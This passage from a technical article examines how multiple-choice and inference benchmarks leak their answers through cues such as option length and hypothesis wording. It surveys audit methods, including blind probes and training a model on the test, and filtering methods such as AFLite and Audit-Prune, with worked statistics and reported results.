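assuming that the cue is equally strong among the questions it does not know. A model that knows half of the answers gains 9.1 points, and one that knows 95% gains 0.9 points. The cue therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones.

It can also change the ranking of models that know the same amount, because some rely on length more than others, as the bird experiment showed. Suppose two models each know 90% of the answers. On the rest, one guesses at random and the other picks the longest option, so their total scores are 92.5% and 94.3%. On Ermilov's list of 72 models, that is roughly the difference between 42nd and 28th place.

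The length cue is also stronger in the hard questions. The correct answer is the longest option in 55.6% of them, compared with 40.5% of the medium questions. Models at every level did worse on the medium questions, and Ermilov mentions the weaker length cue as one difference between the two groups.

Ermilov reports that models picked the longest option 38% to 47% of the time. This rate does not show whether they used length as a cue, since a model that answered every question correctly would pick the longest option 43.2% of the time. Their mistakes on questions where the longest option is wrong would be more informative. There, it is one of three distractors, so a model with no preference for length should choose it in about a third of its mistakes.

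### Matching lengths

Lengthening the distractors to match the keys' average length can still leave the correct answer identifiable by length. Suppose every key has 12 words and its distractors have 6, 6 and 24. The distractors also average 12 words, but a test-taker can score 100% by always choosing the second-longest option.

A better check is to rank the options in each item by length. The key should be longest, second, third and shortest about equally often. But even this is not enough, as four items with 12-word keys show:

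| Words in the distractors | Rank of the key |
|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | longest |
| 6, 9, 15 | second |
| 9, 15, 18 | third |
| 15, 18, 21 | shortest |

The ranks are perfectly even, yet the 12-word option is always correct.

To remove the cue, the lengths in an item must carry no information about which option is the key. One way is to choose four lengths for each item before anyone writes the options, then draw lots for which length the key gets. If the finished options have exactly these lengths, then for every option *i*

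$$P(\text{option } i \text{ is the key} \mid \ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3, \ell_4) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

where the ℓs are the four lengths. Any rule that uses only length then scores 25% on average, in every subject and at every level of difficulty. Giving all four options the same length is the simplest case.

Language models do not reliably write to a given length, so a program has to measure the options. When an option misses its target length, the program should have the model rewrite it rather than discard the item. True statements often need qualifications, so a model will probably miss the target more often when the correct answer has to be short. Discarding those items would leave too many with long correct answers, and length would again be a cue.

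Options with equal word counts can still differ in character count, so the designer also has to choose which to measure. Padding only the distractors with technical detail, as in FormationEval's repair, may create a new cue that marks them as wrong, so the designer should check the wording again after matching the lengths.

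## How can a designer find shortcuts before release?

Researchers found most of the patterns described so far only after the benchmarks were released. A designer can find many of them earlier with a series of audits. The quickest takes minutes and needs no model, while the strongest requires training a language model on the test itself.

### Strategies that ignore the content

As a first audit, a designer can score a few fixed strategies on the finished items, such as always answering A, always picking the longest option, or giving each template its most common answer. Always answering B would have scored 50.3% on VietMed-MCQ, and always picking the longest option would have scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for chance on both.

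A strategy that learns from the data needs to be scored on separate items. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 20 templates with ten questions each, and a coin toss decided every answer. A strategy that always gives each template's more common answer would appear to score 62% on average, but it would be right only half the time on new questions from the same templates. To avoid this mistake, the designer can find the common answers on one half of the items and score them on the other half.

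In tests of AI agents, the equivalent is an agent that does nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check of τ-bench that runs no model and instead feeds recorded, edited and empty runs to the benchmark's own scoring program. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks (4.3%), slightly less than the 6% that Zhu and colleagues report. They also point out that some tasks leave the database unchanged and require only a short text such as "4" in the reply. An agent that prints all the data it can find would pass these, so it is worth scoring too.

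### Hiding part of the item

Fixed strategies catch only the patterns the designer thought of. A *partial-input probe*, which is given each item with an essential part missing, can find others. Such probes became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a system is given two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and classifies the hypothesis as necessarily true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or necessarily false (contradiction).

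For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. Without the caption, a reader should not be able to tell which label any of these hypotheses has.

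Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the figures were about 53% and 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use general words for entailment, add a purpose or a cause for neutral, and use negations for contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged this, since "animals" and "outdoors", which appeared in an example there, both became signs of entailment. A designer who puts example items in a language model's prompt runs the same risk.

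Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar probe on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. Four of the ten show how to read such results:

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The probe's 85.3% on ADD-1 is not alarming, because a constant answer scores the same. Its result on SPR is more worrying for designers of generated tests, because a program made SPR's hypotheses from templates (one example is "The judge was aware of the dismissing"). The probe saw only the hypotheses, yet it beat the best published system, which also saw the premises and scored 80.6%.

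Hypotheses written by language models can be even easier to label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) used three language models to recreate part of SNLI, and BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone reached 86% to 96% accuracy. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), a BERT classifier reached 70.1% on the original hypotheses. The comparison is not exact, because a large pool of people wrote SNLI and only three models wrote the new version.

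### Testing features one at a time

A high blind score shows that a pattern exists but not what it is. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a condition that a designer can check word by word. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the answer. If there are two possible answers, each should be correct for half of the items that contain a given word. Film reviews with the word "amazing" are usually positive, but a reader who understands language doesn't decide on that word alone, so the test should include as many negative reviews with the word as positive ones.

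The standard is strict, but Gardner and colleagues allow exceptions. One of their datasets asks whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it, and for some word pairs grammar almost determines the answer.

They also give a simple model of how biased writing breaks the condition. A writer thinks of items at random from a balanced supply, but whenever an item combines a certain word with the answer "no", the writer rejects it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Out of 100 candidates with the word, 50 have the answer "yes" and all of them survive, while 50(1 − *r*) of the others do. The share of "yes" among the survivors is therefore

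$$p = \frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If a writer starts with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items and rejects a third of the "no" items, 60% of the remaining answers are "yes". Collecting more items the same way leaves that share at 60% and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

To decide whether an observed share could be luck, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. If a feature appears in *n* items, a share p̂ of these have a given answer, and p₀ is the share expected without any bias, then

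$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For a word that goes with "yes" 60% of the time, p̂ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.5. If the word appears in 100 items, the denominator is 0.05 and *z* is 2. If it appears in 400, the denominator is 0.025 and *z* is 4. A word with no connection to the answer would reach a *z* of 2 by chance about 2.3% of the time, and 4 about 0.003% of the time.

These probabilities apply to a single word chosen in advance. SNLI contains 28,000 different words, so about 640 would have a *z* above 2 even if none were related to the answer. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 1% risk across 28,000 words, the test for each word can have a risk of only 0.01/28,000, which requires a *z* of nearly 5. A 60% cue must then appear in about 615 items to be detected. A designer of a small benchmark does better to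 test a short list of suspected features. With 20 features, the required *z* falls to about 3.3, and 270 items are enough to detect the same cue.

The test also assumes the items are independent. Ten questions about one room may share an answer for a single reason, and counting them as separate evidence then makes *z* too large.

A cue can have a high *z* but predict the answer only weakly. In a very large dataset, a word that goes with "yes" 51% of the time will pass the test, although following it gains only one percentage point of accuracy on the items that contain it. Gardner and colleagues argue that models still respond to such weak cues. They took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words instead of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points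 higher for the high-*z* words. However, a model may treat a word on its own differently from the same word in a sentence.

Checking single words misses cues made of word combinations, such as "not bad" and "very good" in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example. Finding those requires a model that takes the whole visible text as input.

### Blind tests with prompted models

The easiest such test is to give an existing model the items with a part missing. In *MIRAGE* (2026), four leading models answered questions about images without seeing them. On every benchmark, each model kept more than half of the score it got with the images. *MIRAGE* reports the score without images as a fraction of the full score, which can exaggerate the problem on multiple-choice tests. If a model scores 45% on a four-option test with images and 25% by guessing without them, the fraction is 56%, even though the model extracted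 nothing from the text.

Pooling several models similarly makes it hard to separate shortcuts from lucky guesses. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. Five independent random guessers would reach 76% by the same count on a four-option test, so the 46.1% is hard to interpret without knowing the question format. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Across the ten domains, the gain in accuracy from adding images ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points.

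The wording of the prompt matters too, because a model may decline to answer an incomplete question. When Balepur and colleagues gave models only the answer options from ARC, they told the models to use any strategy necessary. With a standard prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to abstentions, which don't show how guessable the items are.

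Even a well-prompted model reveals only the shortcuts it can already use. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which six open models averaged 16 to 45 points more with the image than without it. The designers conclude that the benchmark has no sizable set of questions answerable from text alone. The conclusion is fair for these six models, but none of them had trained on the benchmark's patterns, and a model that had might answer more questions without the image.

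### Training a model on the test itself

The *Test-set Stress-Test* of Brown and colleagues measures what a model could learn from a benchmark's text. Like the audit of six wording features, it divides the items into five parts, called *folds*, and scores each fold after training on the other four. The main version trains Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, on the questions, options and answers. It then subtracts the model's *zero-shot* score, which is its score before this training.

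For multiple-choice items, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. For numerical items, it gives partial credit for close answers. The subtraction removes what the model already knew, leaving what it learned from the test. The procedure took 36 minutes on a single graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference | GPT-4o without images |
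|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

A designer using only a prompted probe would have missed the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that require an image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so both looked sound. Training then raised its score more than twice as much on VSI-Bench as on MMStar.

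MMMU shows why a designer also needs the prompted probe. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its text, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from knowledge it already had. (The −0.7 depends somewhat on the scoring. Counting only the model's top choice gives +5.4.)

The VSI-Bench result is also close to the 18.8-point gain in blind score that Brown's team found after training LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 other questions from the same templates. The two models and scoring rules differ, so the match is partly luck, but the audit was still a good warning and required no separate training data.

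A second version replaces the language model with a *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It runs in seconds and shows which cues matter, but someone must choose its features by hand, such as the object a question mentions and the average answer for that object in the training folds. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that gives the most frequent answer. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. A designer could drop questions about dishwashers, which are all about the same size, or choose objects whose sizes vary more.

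An audit can give a false alarm in several ways. A feature computed from the held-out item's own answer reveals that answer, so Brown and colleagues recommend scrambling the held-out answers and checking that no feature changes. Putting questions about the same room in different folds can also inflate the score. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0% to 38.8%, and the language model's gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The language model may also improve just by learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, Qwen2-7B often replied with a word instead of a letter before training. Marking those replies wrong would have increased the measured gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, so the researchers gave those replies the credit expected from guessing.

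The procedure also scores each item separately. Brown and colleagues use these scores to choose which items to delete, a method they call Iterative Bias Pruning.

### What a low blind score can miss

Chandak and colleagues point out that a probe's score is a lower bound, because another classifier may separate the correct options from the incorrect ones better. Their Qwen3-4B, for example, scored far higher on MMLU-Pro's options after training than with prompting alone. A designer can therefore report that a particular probe found no shortcut, but not that none exists.

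There is a further gap that no improvement to the probe can close. Feng and colleagues constructed a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together give the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
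| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a probe that sees only one sentence cannot use that sentence's code word to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can still score 100% by memorising nine combinations.

Real data has weaker patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave their BERT classifier only the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so adding the noun fixed about 15% of the errors. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the added noun was "camera". In the training data, children in captions that end with "camera" tend to be smiling.

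A designer can look for such cues by giving a probe crude facts about the whole item, such as how many words its parts share. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis with no new words is an entailment about 96% of the time. A probe given only the hypothesis cannot use this cue. A text-only audit cannot find a cue in the images, so a designer would need a separate probe that is given the images without the questions.

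### Whether models use the cues they could use

A cue that a probe can exploit may have no effect on a model that sees the whole item. Subtracting the blind score from the full score does not show whether it does, because a model that guesses when the question is hidden may still read the question when it is shown.

Gururangan and colleagues inferred that models relied on cues because the best of their three systems scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only probe got right and 72.7% on the rest. But the items the probe got wrong could be harder for other reasons. A better test changes the item so that the cue points to the wrong answer.

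In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited 600 items that simple models had labelled correctly, half of them from SNLI. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from contradiction to entailment when the context moved the girl from a lush green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original data, got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, compared with 91% of the original test. It did poorly only on items that changed from neutral to entailment, where it got 42%. So it mostly used the context, although cues in the hypothesis may account for some of the drop.

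*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on such cues even when given complete items. How much they rely on them depends on the task and the data.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks for questions whose correct answers could serve as each other's distractors. They used these questions to build 820 two-option items, in pairs that share the same options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different correct answers. A model that ignores the questions therefore cannot beat 50%. Twelve language models ranked almost the same on these items as on the original benchmarks. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the number of solved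 examples in the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

This is good evidence that none of the 12 models owed its rank mainly to the options. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because a shortcut that helped every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged. A later result in *BenchMarker* has the same limitation. Balepur and colleagues removed all items with suspected shortcuts from 12 benchmarks, and the ranking of ten newer models did not change. Removing items at random did not change it either. The models also scored slightly lower on the suspected items than on the others (73% compared with 77%, averaged over the benchmarks). If shortcuts greatly raised scores, the models should have scored higher on the suspected items, unless those items are harder in other ways.

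Other cues affect models even when they are given the full input. In the experiment with bird descriptions, GPT-4o had both the question and the photograph but still favoured the longer, more detailed options.

Training can also teach a model to use a cue it previously ignored. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the error that training minimises, equals the information the image adds once the question is known. If the text of a question nearly determines the answer, this difference is small, so training does very little to make a model use the image. A designer therefore has reason to fix a strong cue even if current models ignore it, because a later model may be trained on data from the same generator.

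## Does deleting the items that can be guessed clean a benchmark?

*Filtering*, the obvious repair, deletes the items that a probe can answer blind. It requires no new writing, and the remaining items keep their verified keys. Some filters target a stated cue, while others delete whatever items a particular model guesses correctly, and the two kinds offer very different protection against shortcuts.

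### From replacing distractors to deleting items

The first filters of this kind replaced wrong answers and kept the items. A language model wrote the wrong endings for SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice test of common sense, and its successor HellaSwag. The designers trained a classifier to spot these endings, replaced the ones it rejected easily, and repeated the process, which is called *adversarial filtering*. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) that this requires replacement text and a newly trained model in every round. The method also leaves machine-written wrong answers beside human-written correct ones, and a later classifier may learn to tell them apart, as Chandak's trained model probably did on HellaSwag and GoldenSwag.

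Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced AFLite, which deletes whole items. Their test asks which of two nouns fits a blank. People wrote the questions in near-identical pairs called twins. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because something is too large, the answer is the trophy, and changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. AFLite then worked as follows:

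1. Train RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions and discard those questions. Use the trained model to turn each remaining question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their keys from the embeddings, and apply it to all the other questions. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
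3. Give each question a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct. A question that was held out 50 times and predicted correctly 45 times scores 0.9.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only scores of at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

This left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered the filter. Around a third of the remaining questions had lost their twin, because AFLite scores each question separately. This is a real drawback, because a cue in the twins' shared wording can't predict the answer when both are present, but it can when only one remains.

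### What AFLite removes

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The task was to tell which of two concentric rings a point belonged to. A linear classifier cannot do this from the coordinates, but they gave 75% of the points extra numbers that hinted at the ring. In one version, AFLite removed most of the shortcut and left the task solvable. After filtering, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 52.4%, while that of a more flexible classifier that could learn the rings fell from 89.9% to 82.5%.

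In this experiment, a linear classifier could succeed only by using the shortcut. With real text, AFLite usually works on embeddings of the complete item, taken from a model already trained on the task. A linear classifier may then answer correctly because of a cue or because the question is easy. One of the deleted WinoGrande questions is about a monkey who loved playing with balls and ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues see an exploitable pattern here, since the positive word "exciting" goes with the balls, which are described positively, but making that match is also close to understanding the sentence.

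The results on SNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, suggest that AFLite removes both kinds of item. Le Bras and colleagues filtered it with embeddings from three models of increasing strength. RoBERTa then trained and took the test on each filtered version:

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa, complete items | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
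| Filtered with ESIM | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The blind score fell sharply, even when the much weaker ESIM supplied the embeddings. People's scores also fell, by up to ten points, although people presumably relied little on the cues. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are just easy. A designer who wants to remove only shortcuts can give the classifiers only the blind part of each item, so that the classifiers cannot succeed by doing the task.

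The smaller size of the filtered sets explains little of the drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random set of items as small as the one the strictest filter left. Repeating the filtering matters more, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% instead of 62.6% when Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single pass with one model.

The 48.5% accuracy that remains without the premise is hard to interpret. The filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions, so always answering "neutral" may now score well above a third. Filtering weakened the cues in the wording but apparently made the labels unbalanced.

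### Audit-Prune: deleting until six cues stop working

Namjoo and colleagues developed Audit-Prune to remove a stated set of cues from a test in which each item pairs a true answer with a false one. They applied it to TruthfulQA, using the six wording features described earlier, such as the number of negations. The designer sets a maximum AUC for a classifier that uses only these features, and the program deletes pairs until the classifier's AUC is at or below that limit.

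To decide which pair to delete next, the program fits the classifier and calculates how much each pair contributes to the overall pattern. For pair *i* and feature *f*, let Δ be the feature's value in the true answer minus its value in the false one, in standard deviations. Let Δ̄ be the average difference over all remaining pairs and β the classifier's weight for the feature. The pair's score is

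$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}| \quad \text{over the features where } \Delta_{i,f} \text{ and } \bar{\Delta}_f \text{ have the same sign}$$

Suppose that true answers usually have more negations and are slightly longer, and that the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for length. A pair whose true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations and half a standard deviation longer scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.65. If the true answer in another pair has fewer negations but is one standard deviation longer, that pair scores 0.1. The program deletes the first pair and keeps the second, where choosing the answer with more negations would be wrong.

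After each deletion, the program refits the classifier and recalculates the scores. This step brought the AUC down to 0.51 with 401 pairs left, whereas without it the program could not get the AUC below 0.583, however many pairs it deleted. Once the AUC is low enough, the program goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that do not push the AUC over the limit.

Namjoo and colleagues chose a limit of 0.53. The program deleted 403 of the 790 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476 in a version they call TruthfulQA-476. They compared it with sets of the same size made by AFLite, using embeddings of the answers alone, and by random deletion:

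| Method | AUC of the six features | Accuracy of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 52.2% |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 58.1% |
| Random deletion | 0.715 | 69.2% |

The comparison favours Audit-Prune, because the table reports the quantity that method minimises. AFLite deletes items based on any pattern its embeddings can detect, and might do better against a probe that uses other features. The AUC of 0.528 may also be slightly too low, since the program used the same 476 pairs to choose the set and to measure it. A stronger probe such as Chandak's Qwen3-4B could still find patterns outside the six features.

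The deletions affected some subjects much more than others. Only 1 of 10 politics pairs, 3 of 16 nutrition pairs and 6 of 22 superstition pairs remained, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often a denial, so deleting items to remove the negation cue removes many of these questions. TruthfulQA-476 is cleaner, but it also tests truthfulness on a somewhat different mix of subjects.

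### Training on the cleaned pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether the cleaned pairs teach a classifier less about style. Besides training the nine classifiers described earlier on the full set, they trained them on random sets of 476 pairs and on TruthfulQA-476, and tested them on the same natural pairs and pairs with reversed cues. Averaged over the nine classifiers, the results were:

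| Training set | Natural pairs | Reversed cues |
|---|---|---|
| Full TruthfulQA | 62.9% | 48.6% |
| Random 476 pairs | 61.4% | 42.9% |
| TruthfulQA-476 | 60.6% | 58.5% |

Cleaning made little difference on natural pairs but raised the average score on pairs with reversed cues by about ten points. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B, for example, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance.

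A tenth classifier, given only the six features, got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on TruthfulQA-476. The small remaining cue still favored the same style as before, and the reversed pairs exaggerate style so much that even a slight preference decides every one. An AUC of 0.528 limits how much the six features can raise a score on TruthfulQA-476, but a classifier can still learn the wrong rule there and fail elsewhere.

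### VSI-Bench-Debiased: filters for each type of question

Brown and colleagues also started from named cues when they cleaned VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding from video. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question. The filter for object sizes, for example, is based on how close an object is to the average size for its kind, and others are based on how often an option or a pair of objects is the answer. Together, the filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

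The main evidence comes from LLaVA-Video-7B after its training on 10,000 questions from the same templates:

| Questions | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Deleting 54% of the questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from which questions were deleted. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, the difference grew from 19.2 to 26.0 after targeted deletion, compared with 19.4 after random deletion. It barely changed for the models with the lowest blind scores, which had learned few of the shortcuts.

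The fall from 44.7 to 32.0 may overstate how much cleaner the test is. LLaVA-Video-7B learned its guesses from unfiltered questions, and the filters removed the questions on which such guesses work. A model trained on filtered questions could learn new ones. For instance, if the filter removes beds of ordinary length, the remaining beds are unusually short or long, and a guess well above or below the average would do better than the average. Brown and colleagues warn that deletion can create such patterns and recommend rerunning their Test-set Stress-Test on any cleaned version, which they had not done for this one.

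Filtering also changed the mix of questions. It deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Easy direction questions therefore went from 4% of the test to 9%, and medium ones from 7% to 2%. This shift alone can change a model's total score, so Brown and colleagues present the filtered set as a separate test, not a replacement.

Their automated method, *Iterative Bias Pruning*, follows AFLite's loop but uses a probe that never sees the video. It scores every question, deletes a batch of the most guessable ones, and scores the rest again. The results depended on how it divided up the deletions:

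| Method | Deleted | Difference between video and blind scores | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The automatic version achieved about half the improvement of the hand-written filters, and only when it worked within question types. On MMMU, where there had been little to learn in the stress test, deleting 100 of the 900 questions this way had no more effect than deleting 100 at random.

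Which questions get deleted depends largely on the choice of probe. Brown and colleagues had a language model select 200 VSI-Bench questions for deletion and a random forest select 1,000. The two lists shared only 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods ranked questions by somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a low score from the probe that chose the deletions is weak evidence of how another probe would score.

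### Filtering an exam against one model

Ovcharov tested this problem directly on the Ukrainian judges' exam, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter. The model saw the four options of each item without the question, in eight random orders to cancel out any preference for a position. By guessing, it would pick the key at least five times out of eight with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{8-k} \approx 0.027$$

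Ovcharov therefore deleted every item with five or more correct answers, which should cost fewer than 3% of the items that reveal nothing.

Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, while chance would produce fewer than one such item. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 68%.

The table compares blind scores on the items the filter kept with those on a sample of 200 it deleted. The last column estimates the blind score on the whole exam by weighting these two scores by the shares of items kept and deleted.

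| Model | Kept items | Deleted items | Whole exam, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 80.0% | 40% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 64.5% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 60% |

The deleted items were guessable for the other models too, so the filter found a real weakness. But GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of the remaining items correctly without seeing the question. Deleting a third of the exam lowered its blind score by only about nine points, but roughly halved Haiku's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% blind on the kept items. Of 18 models that took no part in the filtering, 14 scored within about three points of what their preference for certain answer positions alone would earn, so a designer who tested the filtered exam on only those 14 would have thought it was clean.

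Strong models might have memorised the exam, which has been public since 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce its wording, which cannot be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. But it was no better at answering those items blind than the others, so memory probably does not explain its score.

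Replacing the distractors worked no better than deleting items. Using correct answers to other questions as distractors lowered Sonnet's blind score to 16.8%, which is below chance and can therefore be exploited too. When Sonnet could see the question, its score fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, so the items were still answerable.

### A law test that gives nothing away in its options

LEXam, the Swiss law test mentioned earlier, needed no filter. Its questions list numbered statements, and options such as "i and iii" only refer to them by number. Ovcharov ran the same blind test on LEXam's 1,655 four-option items. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8%, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% when they could see the questions.

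Both tests cover law, so the difference probably comes from the format. An option in the Ukrainian exam is usually a complete legal statement, which a model with enough legal knowledge can evaluate on its own. A LEXam option such as "i and iii" cannot be true or false without the list it refers to. The label prior could still be skewed, for example if "i and iii" were correct more often than "ii and iv". Models not trained on LEXam could not exploit this skew, so the designer should also count how often each combination is correct.

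### What each kind of filter guarantees

Audit-Prune limits what a test-taker can gain from six stated features, but not from any other cue. The limit is a property of the remaining items, so it applies to any current or future model that relies on those features the way the classifier does.

Ovcharov's filter needs no list of cues, but it guarantees much less, only that Haiku does badly on the items that are kept. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option items. A weak and a strong model both recognise the correct option in 300 of them, only the strong model recognises it in another 300, and neither recognises it in the other 400. When a model does not recognise the correct option, it guesses.

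| | Weak model, blind | Strong model, blind |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 47.5% | 70% |
| After deleting the 300 that the weak model recognises | 25% | 57% |

The weak model now scores at chance, but the strong one can still identify the key in 300 of the 700 remaining items. Filtering again with the strong model would leave 400 items, and the next model would still be able to identify the key in some of them. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. Using several models would help to the extent that they identify the key in different items.

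AFLite falls between the two. It has no list of cues, but it trains its classifiers on the dataset, so it can find regularities that a prompted model would not yet have learned. That may be why filtering SNLI with the weak ESIM brought RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score most of the way down. Weak and strong models can both learn simple word patterns, whereas recognising a plausible legal statement requires knowledge, which stronger models have more of.

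### Do filtered benchmarks rank models fairly?

Filtering a benchmark with a language model may put that model at a disadvantage, because the filter deletes the items that are easy for that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They ran the AFLite filter on the test items, using each model in turn as its basis, then compared all 18 models on the remaining items.

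Almost every model fell several places when it had served as the filter, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The tested versions were trained separately from the filtering versions, so sharing a base model was enough to cause the drop.

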